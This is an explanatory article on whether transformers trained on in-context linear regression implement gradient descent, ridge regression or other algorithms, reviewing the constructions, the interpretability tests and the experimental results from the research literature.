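# Do Transformers Trained on Regression Learn Gradient Descent?

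## What is in-context regression, and which algorithms could solve it?

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of items and predicts a missing or next item. Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, and they can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given a few French words with their English translations, such a model translates the next French word. In-context learning is hard to study in language because nobody can write down the ideal method for comparison. In 2022 several groups therefore turned to linear regression, which has textbook solutions. They trained transformers from scratch on synthetic regression problems and tried to work out which algorithm the trained networks run on new problems. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson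 and colleagues (2023) argued that it is gradient descent, which improves a model by repeatedly moving its weights in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The main alternatives are ridge regression, a Newton-like method, and procedures that work only on data resembling the training data.

### The task

Each in-context regression problem has a random weight vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, which the network is not given. The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are also random, and each has a target $y_i = w^\top x_i$, with random noise added in some experiments. The network receives the sequence $x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n$, followed by a query input $x_q$, and must output a number close to $w^\top x_q$.

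Training repeats this with a new $w$ every time. At each step the computer draws a batch of fresh tasks, measures the squared error of the network's predictions, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M_\theta(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x_q) - w^\top x_q\big)^2\Big],$$

where $M_\theta$ is the network and the average runs over tasks and inputs. Some experiments score only the final query, while others average the error over every point in the sequence, so that the network has to predict after no examples, after one, after two and so on.

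In-context regression involves two kinds of weights. The network's weights $\theta$ change during training and then stay fixed. The regression weights $w$ differ from task to task, so the network has to represent any information about a particular task's $w$ in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing one sequence.

### How a transformer processes the examples

The network first turns the sequence into vectors called tokens, one per position. An experimenter can give each input $x_i$ and each target $y_i$ its own token, or combine the two into one. If they are separate, the network must bring each pair together before it can do much else, a step called token binding.

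The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there, so each position carries a running sum from the first layer to the last. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map computes the prediction from the vector at the query's position.

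A standard layer consists of attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and it is the only way the query's position can get information from the examples.

Attention works as follows. From the vector $e_j$ at each position, the layer computes three further vectors with three learned matrices: a query vector $W_Q e_j$, a key vector $W_K e_j$ and a value vector $W_V e_j$. (Every position has a query vector, so the term has little to do with the query $x_q$.) The dot product of position $j$'s query vector with position $i$'s key vector gives a score,

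$$s_{ji} = (W_K e_i)^\top (W_Q e_j),$$

and the layer turns scores into attention weights $a_{ji}$, which set how much of each value vector flows to position $j$:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_i a_{ji}\, W_V e_i .$$

$P$ is a fourth learned matrix. In softmax attention, $a_{ji} = \exp(s_{ji}) / \sum_l \exp(s_{jl})$, usually after the scores are rescaled. These weights are positive and sum to one, so position $j$ receives a weighted average of value vectors. In linear attention, $a_{ji} = s_{ji}$, so a weight can be negative or large. Language models generally use softmax attention, but theorists like linear attention because its algebra is simple enough to compare with known algorithms. A layer usually runs several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. In a transformer that reads from left to right, a mask lets each position attend only to itself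 and earlier positions.

### What a trained transformer achieves

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) started this line of research with *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a GPT-2-type transformer with 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions. They drew the inputs and each task's hidden weights from a standard normal distribution. Training ran for 500,000 steps with 64 new tasks per step, or 32 million tasks in all.

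Garg and colleagues reported the squared error divided by 20, so that a network that always answered zero would score 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the linear fit with the smallest squared error on the examples, has zero error from 20 examples on, because 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. With fewer examples, many weight vectors fit equally well, and least squares takes the one with the smallest norm, which is the projection of $w$ onto the directions that the examples cover. The transformer tracked least squares there too. When they moved the query, its output changed fastest in almost exactly the direction of the projected $w$.

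The network computes its answer from the examples in its prompt, rather than by storing its training tasks and looking up the nearest one. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best match among 32 million stored weight vectors would still give an error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors, where the best stored vector would give an error of about 0.5. Its error was close to the original network's, which is too low for lookup to explain.

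Which algorithm the transformer uses is harder to determine, because least squares describes an output, and many procedures produce that output or something close to it. The small remaining error is consistent with either an iterative method that stops early or an exact method that the network carries out imprecisely.

### The candidate algorithms

The examples form a matrix $X$, whose rows are the inputs $x_i^\top$, and a vector $y$ of targets. Each candidate algorithm produces an estimate $\hat w$ and predicts $\hat w^\top x_q$. The squared error on the examples is $L(\hat w) = \tfrac12 \|X\hat w - y\|^2$.

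Gradient descent starts from $\hat w_0 = 0$ and repeats

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \eta\, X^\top (X \hat w_t - y),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. (Many papers divide the loss by $n$, which only rescales $\eta$.) The first step gives $\hat w_1 = \eta X^\top y = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and hence the prediction $\eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_q$: a sum of the targets, each multiplied by the dot product of its input with the query. That sum already looks like attention.

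One step of gradient descent is a weak method, however. One of Garg and colleagues' simple baselines averaged the products $y_i x_i$, which is a gradient step from zero with $\eta = 1/n$, and it did far worse than the transformer. A better step size would still have left its error far above the transformer's. For standard normal inputs, the best fixed step size is $1/(n+d+1)$, which gives an expected error, on the same scale, of $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, that is 0.34, compared with 0.0006 for the transformer. If the transformer runs gradient descent, it takes many steps or improves on the plain version.

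Preconditioned gradient descent is one such improvement. It multiplies the step by a matrix $C$ that rescales directions:

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t - \eta\, C X^\top (X \hat w_t - y).$$

With $C = (X^\top X)^{-1}$ and $\eta = 1$, a single step gives the least-squares solution, but that matrix differs for every set of examples and takes a lot of computation. A network can more easily store in its weights one fixed $C$ suited to its training inputs. However, Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a preconditioner that speeds up typical tasks can be useless or harmful when the inputs have a different covariance.

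Least squares in closed form is $\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$ when the inverse exists, and otherwise the smallest-norm solution, for which one replaces the inverse by the pseudoinverse. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\hat w\|^2$ to the loss. Setting the gradient $X^\top(X\hat w - y) + \mu \hat w$ to zero gives

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1} X^\top y ,$$

and as $\mu$ shrinks to zero this becomes least squares. The Newton-Schulz iteration aims at the same inverse by a different route: it improves an estimate of the inverse step by step and squares the remaining error each time, which makes it a serious rival to gradient descent as an account of standard transformers.

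### Why ridge regression is the best possible predictor

If the hidden weights are Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ per entry, and the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then no method has a lower expected squared error than ridge regression with penalty $\mu = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) rely on this result to interpret their experiments.

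The expected squared error of a guess $g$ for an uncertain number $z$ is $\mathrm{Var}(z) + (\mathbb{E}[z] - g)^2$, which is smallest when $g$ is the mean of $z$. The best prediction for the query is therefore the mean of $w^\top x_q$ given the examples, which equals $\mathbb{E}[w \mid \text{examples}]^\top x_q$.

Second, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each $w$ given the examples as proportional to

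$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean is at its peak. The peak is the $w$ that minimizes $\|y - Xw\|^2 + (\sigma^2/\tau^2)\|w\|^2$, which is the ridge problem with $\mu = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. More noise means a larger penalty, which shrinks the estimate closer to zero. Without noise the penalty vanishes, which is why least squares was the right benchmark for Garg and colleagues.

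The training loss is an expected squared error, so under these assumptions training pushes every network towards ridge predictions, whatever its internal computation. Agreement with ridge regression therefore shows that the network does the task well, but it is much weaker evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

The result also depends on how the experimenter drew $w$. Garg and colleagues trained another transformer on weight vectors with only 3 nonzero entries out of 20. Least squares is no longer optimal for these tasks, and the Lasso, a regression method whose penalty favours weight vectors with many zeros, does better. The transformer beat least squares and came close to the Lasso, with errors of 0.58 after 5 examples and 0.09 after 10, against the Lasso's 0.62 and 0.08. A transformer thus need not learn a general-purpose regression method, because its method can be fitted to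 the kind of task used in training.

### Shrinkage along eigen-directions

Gradient descent, ridge regression and least squares have different formulas, but they act on the true weights in a similar way, which can be described using the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $X^\top X$. The eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ of each direction is the sum of the squared components of the inputs along it. A large $\lambda$ means that the examples carry a lot of information about the weights along that direction.

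Take targets without noise, $y = Xw$. Subtracting $w$ from both sides of the gradient descent update gives

$$\hat w_{t+1} - w = (I - \eta X^\top X)(\hat w_t - w),$$

so each step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. From a start at zero, $k$ steps lead to

$$\hat w_k = \big[I - (I - \eta X^\top X)^k\big]\, w .$$

Along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the gradient descent estimate after $k$ steps is the true weight times $1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^k$. Substituting $y = Xw$ into the ridge formula gives $(X^\top X + \mu I)^{-1} X^\top X\, w$, which multiplies the true weight by $\lambda/(\lambda + \mu)$. For least squares, the factor is 1 if $\lambda > 0$ and 0 if $\lambda = 0$. With noisy targets, the same factors multiply the least-squares estimate along each direction instead of the true weight.

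Statisticians know these factors as spectral filters and have studied them for decades; gradient descent and ridge regression appear side by side as two members of the family in *Principal Component Regression Dominates all Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression* (2026). For gradient descent the factor lies between 0 and 1 and grows with $\lambda$ as long as $\eta$ times the largest eigenvalue is at most 1, a condition that *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* (2026) also states. Some numbers, for three directions with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and a step size of 1:

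| Method | Factor | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 step | $\eta\lambda$ | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^{10}$ | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Gradient descent, 100 steps | $1-(1-\eta\lambda)^{100}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Ridge, $\mu = 0.1$ | $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)$ | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Least squares | 1 if $\lambda > 0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

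Gradient descent learns the well-covered directions faster than the others. In this example the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, is 100, and gradient descent needs about 460 steps to bring the weight in the slowest direction within one per cent of its true value. A 12-layer network that used each layer for one plain step would recover 11 per cent of the true weight in that direction.

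The ten-step row and the ridge row are also rather close. Stopping gradient descent after $k$ steps acts much like a ridge penalty of $1/(\eta k)$, so a network whose predictions resemble ridge regression might be running a limited number of gradient descent steps. The two curves differ at intermediate eigenvalues, so an experimenter can tell them apart by using inputs with widely spread eigenvalues. Inputs with nearly equal eigenvalues are a poor test because, if every $\lambda$ is the same, a single gradient step with $\eta = 1/\lambda$ is exactly least squares.

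Noise justifies the ridge factor in particular. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the least-squares estimate is the true weight plus an error of variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The best multiplier for a noisy measurement is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and noise variances, which here is $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda) = \lambda/(\lambda + \sigma^2/\tau^2)$. Directions that the examples barely cover have small $\lambda$, so their estimates are noisy and get a small factor.

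### One gradient step in one attention layer

Linear attention can compute the first gradient step exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this by writing down the matrices for a layer that changes the targets and leaves the regression weights implicit.

Give each example one token, $(x_i, y_i)$, and give the query the token $(x_q, 0)$, with a zero in the slot for the unknown target. Choose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ so that they copy the input part of the token and drop the target, which makes the attention weight between positions $i$ and $j$ equal to $x_i^\top x_j$. Choose $W_V$ and $P$ so that example $i$ contributes $-\eta y_i$ to the target slot and nothing to the input slot. The layer then leaves every input alone and updates every target:

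$$y_j \leftarrow y_j - \eta \sum_i y_i\, x_i^\top x_j .$$

The first gradient step from zero is $\hat w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, and its prediction at $x_j$, $\hat w_1^\top x_j$, is the sum in this update. So the layer replaces each $y_j$ with $y_j - \hat w_1^\top x_j$, the residual after one step. In the query's token, the target slot goes from 0 to $-\hat w_1^\top x_q$, and the network's output map can flip the sign to give the prediction.

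Changing targets is as good as changing weights because for any further correction $\delta$,

$$(\hat w_1 + \delta)^\top x_i - y_i = \delta^\top x_i - (y_i - \hat w_1^\top x_i).$$

The left side is the error of the corrected model on the original targets, and the right side is the error of $\delta$ alone on the new ones. A second layer with the same matrices can therefore carry out the second step of gradient descent by starting again from zero on the new targets. After $k$ layers the query's slot holds $-\hat w_k^\top x_q$. This requires that the query's token not affect the other positions, so von Oswald and colleagues left it out when they computed key and value vectors. This kind of network never stores $\hat w_k$ itself, only its predictions.

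Softmax attention cannot reproduce the sum exactly, since its weights are positive while the dot products $x_i^\top x_j$ are often negative.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, because transformers can also implement other algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues gave two constructions for standard transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. In one, a fixed number of layers performs a gradient step on a single example, using vectors whose size grows in proportion to $d$. In the other, a fixed number of layers updates an exact ridge regression solution to include one more example, using vectors whose size grows in proportion to $d^2$. Stacking more layers repeats either procedure. Akyürek and colleagues noted that a trained network might implement a different algorithm from either of these. Even for the single linear layer, the matrices are not unique.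 The output depends only on the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and multiplying the first by a constant while dividing the second by it leaves every output unchanged. Von Oswald and colleagues had to correct for this when they compared their matrices with the ones that training produced.

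## What would show that a transformer runs a particular algorithm?

Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out which algorithm training produces. A network has a behavioural match with an algorithm if the two give nearly the same predictions for the same examples and query. It has a mechanistic match if its layers also compute the quantities that the algorithm computes, and its prediction depends on them. A behavioural match is easy to measure, but several algorithms can match the same network's predictions.

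### What a system computes and how

The distinction follows one that the neuroscientist David Marr drew in 1982. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to neural networks. Marr's computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures the system uses to reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. Marr's example was a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices, so the order of the items does not affect the total. That description fits both a machine that adds in decimal and one that adds in binary.

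For in-context regression, the computational level is predicting $w^\top x_q$ with the smallest expected squared error. Ku and colleagues note that people understand this level best in neural networks because they write the training objective. Gradient descent and the Newton-Schulz iteration are competing hypotheses at the algorithmic level, and the implementation level concerns particular attention heads and matrices.

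Akyürek and colleagues compared predictions at the computational level and treated the internal procedure as a separate question. They define a "learning algorithm" as any map from a set of examples to a predictor, so ridge regression by matrix inversion and ridge regression by a long iteration count as the same algorithm, although their steps have little in common. Some disagreements about which algorithm a transformer has learned arise because "algorithm" can mean either the map or the steps that compute it.

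### Two measures of agreement in outputs

Akyürek and colleagues compared predictors in two ways. The squared prediction difference between predictors $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathrm{SPD}(A, B) = \mathbb{E}\big[(A(D, x_q) - B(D, x_q))^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and the average runs over tasks and queries.

The other measure compares weight vectors. A transformer does not output a weight vector, but an experimenter can infer one. She keeps the examples $D$ fixed, samples many new queries $x'_1, \dots, x'_T$, records the network's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to those predictions:

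$$\hat w_A = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{j=1}^{T} \big(A(D, x'_j) - w^\top x'_j\big)^2 .$$

Let $\hat w_A$ and $\hat w_B$ be the implied weight vectors of two predictors. The average of $\|\hat w_A - \hat w_B\|^2$ over sets of examples measures how much these weights differ. Ridge regression and similar methods already produce a weight vector, so Akyürek and colleagues used it directly.

If both predictors are exactly linear in the query and the queries have covariance $\Sigma$, the squared prediction difference is the average of $\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta$, with $\delta = \hat w_A - \hat w_B$. For standard normal queries $\Sigma$ is the identity, and the two measures are equal. They differ when the queries vary much more in some directions than in others, because the prediction difference then gives little weight to directions in which the queries vary little. They also differ when the network's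 output is not linear in the query, because the fit returns only the closest linear model. The size of the fitting error therefore matters too.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, instead used cosine similarity to compare two methods' prediction errors and their implied weight vectors. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so a network whose implied weights were exactly half the least-squares weights would score a perfect 1 on the weight comparison, although it would predict badly.

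### Why agreement in outputs proves little

As the previous section explained, ridge regression with the right penalty is the best possible predictor when the weights and the noise are Gaussian. Call its prediction $f^*$, write $z = w^\top x_q$ for the true answer, and let $M$ be any network's prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(M - z)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(M - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f^* - z)^2].$$

The cross term is zero because $f^*$ is the mean of $z$ given the examples and the query, so the error $f^* - z$ averages to zero for every input. The last term does not depend on the network. The middle term is the squared prediction difference between the network and ridge regression, and it equals how much the network's loss exceeds the minimum.

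So on data like the training data, predicting nearly the same values as ridge regression is equivalent to having a low loss, and any procedure that reaches that loss agrees with ridge regression equally well. The argument also covers sets with fewer examples than dimensions, where many weight vectors fit. A network's choice of the smallest-norm solution doesn't reveal its method, because with Gaussian weights and no noise that solution gives the best prediction. Akyürek and colleagues suggested this as the reason their networks chose it.

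Networks that fall short of the minimum are more informative, because different methods fall short in different ways. For example, a shallow network that ran a few steps of gradient descent would underestimate the weights along directions with small eigenvalues. Ku and colleagues argue more generally that deviations from the ideal solution can direct attention to the algorithmic level.

Whether an experimenter can see such a pattern depends on the data. If the eigenvalues of the inputs' sample covariance are nearly equal, the pattern is hidden, because a suitable ridge penalty reproduces any number of gradient steps almost exactly. Standard normal inputs come close to this case when there are many more examples than dimensions.

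Now take noiseless examples with eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The table gives the fraction of the true weight that each method recovers along each direction:

| Method | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 4 steps of size 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.067 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The gradient descent entries are $1 - 0.5^4$ for the direction with eigenvalue 1 and $1 - 0.95^4$ for the direction with eigenvalue 0.1. They differ from the ridge regression entries (penalty 0.5) by 0.27 in the first direction and 0.02 in the second. Queries along the second direction would therefore hardly separate the two methods. If the true weights are equally large in both directions, queries along the first would give a squared prediction difference about 200 times as large.

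An experimenter can remove the larger gap by choosing the penalty. A penalty of 0.067 matches gradient descent along the direction with eigenvalue 1, but it recovers 0.60 of the weight along the other direction, where gradient descent recovers 0.19. Matching gradient descent there would take a penalty of about 0.44. No single penalty matches gradient descent in both directions, so a test has to cover both at once and let each candidate use its best settings.

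### When two procedures count as the same

A mechanistic claim also requires a criterion for when two algorithms are the same, because one algorithm can take many forms. Lessard and Udell (2025), in *Algebraic characterization of equivalence between oracle-based iterative algorithms*, call two optimization methods equivalent if, from suitable starting points, they evaluate the same sequence of gradients. One of their examples keeps two vectors, $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the combination $2x_2 - x_1$ follows gradient descent exactly. Another method looks almost identical when written out but is not equivalent to gradient descent.

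By this standard, the linear attention construction of von Oswald and colleagues is gradient descent. It updates targets and never stores the regression weights, but each layer uses the gradient at the same point as the textbook method. The standard has limits for ordinary transformers, which have different weights in each layer, because Lessard and Udell consider only methods that apply the same update at every step. They treat even a changing step size as a switch between algorithms. Algorithms with different names can also overlap. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, which reports that a variant of gradient descent can mimic the Newton-Schulz iteration by approximating the inverse implicitly.

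Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that, for networks in general, two algorithmic descriptions are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Equivalence depends on the level of detail, so four gradient steps and five might count as one algorithm in a coarse description and as two in a fine one.

Sun and Toneva tested the idea on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, built a transformer for each, and generated 100 variants of each transformer. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. They then checked whether linear comparisons of internal activations could tell one program's networks from another's. A score near 1 meant that they could not. Networks with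 the same program scored high. The average was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

The method can thus detect differences that accuracy does not show, at least when the programs are known. It also does not require naming the algorithm in advance. Sun and Toneva did not apply it to regression, where one could compare a trained transformer with networks built by hand to run gradient descent and the Newton-Schulz iteration.

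### Stronger tests

The tests that researchers use in practice differ in how many rival explanations survive a positive result.

Comparing weights leaves the fewest alternative explanations. If a network is small enough, one can write down matrices that run the algorithm and check whether the trained matrices match them. An exact match shows that the network runs the algorithm on every possible input. A mismatch is much weaker evidence against it, since different matrices can compute the same thing.

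A related test, interpolation, averages the trained matrices with the constructed ones and measures the loss of the blended network. The test is unreliable unless it first corrects for equivalent forms. For example, if two equivalent linear attention layers differ only in the sign of both $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, averaging these products gives zero, and the blended layer does nothing. After the correction, a low loss all the way from one set of weights to the other is good evidence that the two solutions are close, though two slightly different procedures could also pass. Both tests need a reference construction with a similar layout, which is feasible for a few layers of linear attention but much harder for a deep transformer with softmax attention and MLPs.

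The next test is a causal intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one set of examples, replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another set, and checks whether the prediction changes as the algorithm's would after the same swap. For gradient descent, the swapped quantity might be the residuals after two steps. A match rules out the possibility that the network contains the quantity but doesn't use it.

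Passing an intervention test does not single out one algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two different algorithms for XOR passed the test perfectly, and together they fitted the network's activations in 159 ways. Across the paper's wider set of trained networks, fewer than 2 per cent had only one valid fit. A vector of 20 real numbers is probably harder to match by accident than a single bit, but these results are a reason to test rival algorithms as well as the favoured one.

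The outcome also depends on how the experimenter translates activations into the algorithm's quantities. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a sufficiently flexible translation can align any network with any algorithm. In one experiment they reached 100 per cent accuracy on an intervention test using language models with random weights. Restricting the translation to linear maps avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also connects what a system implements with which operations on it count as evidence. An intervention on a regression transformer is therefore most convincing when the researchers restrict the translation before they see the results.

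Researchers can also test the network on data that differ from its training data, which requires no access to its internals. The argument from the best predictor applies only to the training distribution. If the covariance matrix of the inputs has different eigenvalues, for example, training has not pushed the network towards ridge regression on those inputs, and the candidate algorithms can give clearly different predictions. If the network's predictions don't match those of a candidate, it has not learned that algorithm as a general method, though it might still run it within the range of its training data. Matching predictions cannot distinguish between procedures with the same output, such as exact least squares and an iteration that has converged.

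The test can also expose differences between networks that perform alike. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, trained transformers that differed only in their random seeds, then altered examples to force a chosen wrong answer from one of them. Among the larger networks, these alterations often failed on the others, even though the networks had similar errors on ordinary data.

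Convergence over layers is a behavioural test repeated at every depth. Fu and colleagues retrained the final output map after each layer to get a prediction, then compared the sequence of predictions with an algorithm's successive steps. This can rule out an algorithm that improves at the wrong rate. For example, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to the condition number for plain gradient descent, but only with its logarithm for the Newton-Schulz iteration. The test can't rule out other methods with a similar rate. It also assumes that layers correspond to steps, and the experimenter usually chooses how many steps to pair with each layer.

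Probes rule out the fewest alternative algorithms. A probe that recovers a quantity from the activations shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, and a powerful probe may compute the quantity itself. Akyürek and colleagues controlled for the second problem by running the same probes on a transformer whose training tasks all shared one weight vector, so it did not need to learn from the examples.

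The quantity a probe looks for also matters. Akyürek and colleagues looked for $X^\top y$ and the least-squares weights. Gradient descent and ridge regression both use $X^\top y$, and every candidate approaches the least-squares weights on noiseless data if it runs for long enough, so finding either quantity is consistent with all of them. Probing for a quantity specific to one method, such as the gradient descent estimate after exactly two steps, would distinguish them better.

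Because the tests fail in different ways, together they can support a conclusion that none supports alone. Méloux and colleagues recommend checking an explanation against several criteria. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives an example outside regression, in transformers that learn artificial languages from sample strings. Attention patterns, probes and output comparisons all indicated that these networks rely on counts of short symbol sequences. For regression, a probe could locate a candidate quantity, an intervention could check whether the prediction depends on it, and data unlike the training inputs could show whether the procedure still works.

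## Which regression method do a trained transformer's predictions match?

In 2022 Akyürek and colleagues compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of several textbook methods. Large networks matched the best possible predictor, which is least squares on noiseless data and ridge regression on noisy data. Smaller networks did not match it, and their depth and width determined which method they came closest to. Akyürek and colleagues called these ranges of size "phases", which suggests that the algorithm changes from one to the next. But the same pattern would appear if every network came as close to the best predictor as its size allowed.

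### Large networks on noiseless data

The main problems had 8 dimensions, and each training sequence had 40 pairs. Akyürek and colleagues drew the inputs and the weight vectors from standard normal distributions. They tried depths of 1 to 16 layers, hidden sizes (the length of the vector at each position) of 16 to 1,024, and 1 to 8 attention heads. The network with the lowest validation loss had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 heads.

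They compared this network with five methods. Nearest neighbours averages the targets of the three earlier inputs closest to the query, and one version gives closer inputs more weight. One-pass stochastic gradient descent takes one gradient step on each example in turn. Batch gradient descent takes a single step on all the examples together. The other two were least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

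The transformer's predictions were clearly closest to those of least squares. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between the two predictions, divided by the dimension, was below 0.01. On that scale, always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The implied weight vectors agreed equally well. The agreement held even with fewer than 8 examples, where least squares means the smallest-norm solution.

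The transformer's predictions fit nearest neighbours poorly. This is evidence against it averaging the targets of the examples most similar to the query, which it could easily have learned to do because softmax attention computes weighted averages. The poor fit to the two gradient methods rules out a single batch step and a single pass through the examples. Many steps on all the examples remain possible, because Akyürek and colleagues did not include that method. Gradient descent from zero also ends at the smallest-norm least-squares solution if it runs for long enough.

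Gradient descent, ridge regression and the Newton-Schulz iteration all predict $\hat w^\top x_q$, which is linear in the query, so none of them exactly fits a result from Akyürek and colleagues. They measured how well the implied weight vector reproduced the network's outputs. The fit was imperfect with few examples and improved as the number of examples approached the dimension. The network's predictions were therefore close to least squares in that range, but some other computation contributed to them.

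### Noise and the ridge penalty

Akyürek and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the targets. They varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the variance $\tau^2$ of the hidden weights, and compared the transformer with ridge regression at different penalties, again in 8 dimensions with fewer than 8 examples. For every pair of variances, the transformer's predictions best matched ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, the value that minimizes the expected error.

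So the amount of shrinkage depends on the training data and is not fixed by the architecture. The network could be approximating ridge regression by stopping gradient descent early, in which case training on noisier data would have to produce fewer or smaller steps. It could also be computing the exact solution, with the penalty stored in its weights. For the reason given in the previous section, we can't distinguish these possibilities by showing that the predictions match the best ridge predictor.

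Each network in this experiment handled only one noise level. If the noise varies from sequence to sequence, no single penalty is right for every sequence, and the network has to infer from the examples how much to shrink its estimate.

### One network for several kinds of regression

A statistician who doesn't know the noise level might try several penalties and keep the one that best predicts held-out data. In *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), Bai, Chen and colleagues proved that a transformer can do something similar in one forward pass. They call this in-context algorithm selection, meaning that a single network applies different procedures to different sequences based only on the examples.

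Their construction has four steps:

1. It splits the examples into a training part and a validation part.
2. It runs $K$ ridge regressions in parallel on the training part, each with its own penalty. Each one uses gradient descent, with one layer per step.
3. It computes the error of each resulting predictor on the validation part.
4. It outputs a weighted average of the predictors whose validation error is close to the smallest.

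The last two steps take only three layers, and the number of heads grows in proportion to $K$. The number of gradient descent layers grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy and in proportion to the condition number of the ridge problem. Bai and colleagues proved that, for data with $K$ possible noise levels, such a network's error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a term of order $(\log K/n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, if $n$ and the dimension are large enough.

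They also constructed a network that chooses its method based on the data. One attention layer with six heads checks whether every target is 0 or 1. If so, the network runs logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification. Otherwise, it runs least squares.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist. Bai and colleagues also proved that, with enough training sequences, the network with the lowest training loss comes close to the best possible error. This result assumes that training finds that network. It covers only the network's predictions, so the network need not split its examples or compare penalties.

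Bai and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 20-dimensional problems and reported results for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. Each hidden weight had variance 1/20, so the best ridge penalties were 0.2 and 5, respectively. After 20 examples, one network trained on a mixture of noise levels came close to the lowest possible error at both levels and beat ridge regression with any single penalty. Networks trained on only one level did well on it and worse on the other. A GPT-2-type network trained on both levels tracked ridge regression with the correct penalty at every number of examples up to 40.

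A network that did this well must adapt its shrinkage to the examples. Bai and colleagues concluded that it performs algorithm selection "to some extent". They did not examine the network's internal workings, which they listed as a question for future research.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, argued that no selection step is needed to explain such results. When tasks come from several families, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

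$$\hat y = \sum_k \beta_k\, \hat y_k ,$$

where $\hat y_k$ is the best prediction if the task belongs to family $k$, and $\beta_k$ is the probability of that family given the examples. As examples accumulate, one $\beta_k$ approaches 1, and the average looks like a choice.

Panwar and colleagues tested this on 10-dimensional problems drawn from two families. The first hidden weight was always 3 in one family and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were standard normal. The transformer's errors and implied weights almost exactly matched the formula. They then set the first coordinate of every input to zero, so that the examples carried no information about the family. A network that used only one family's weight would have an implied first weight of 3 or −3. The transformer's implied first weight stayed near 0, the average of the two, however many examples it received. For another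 transformer, trained with the first family in two thirds of its tasks, the implied first weight was about 1, as the formula predicts ($3 \times \tfrac23 - 3 \times \tfrac13 = 1$).

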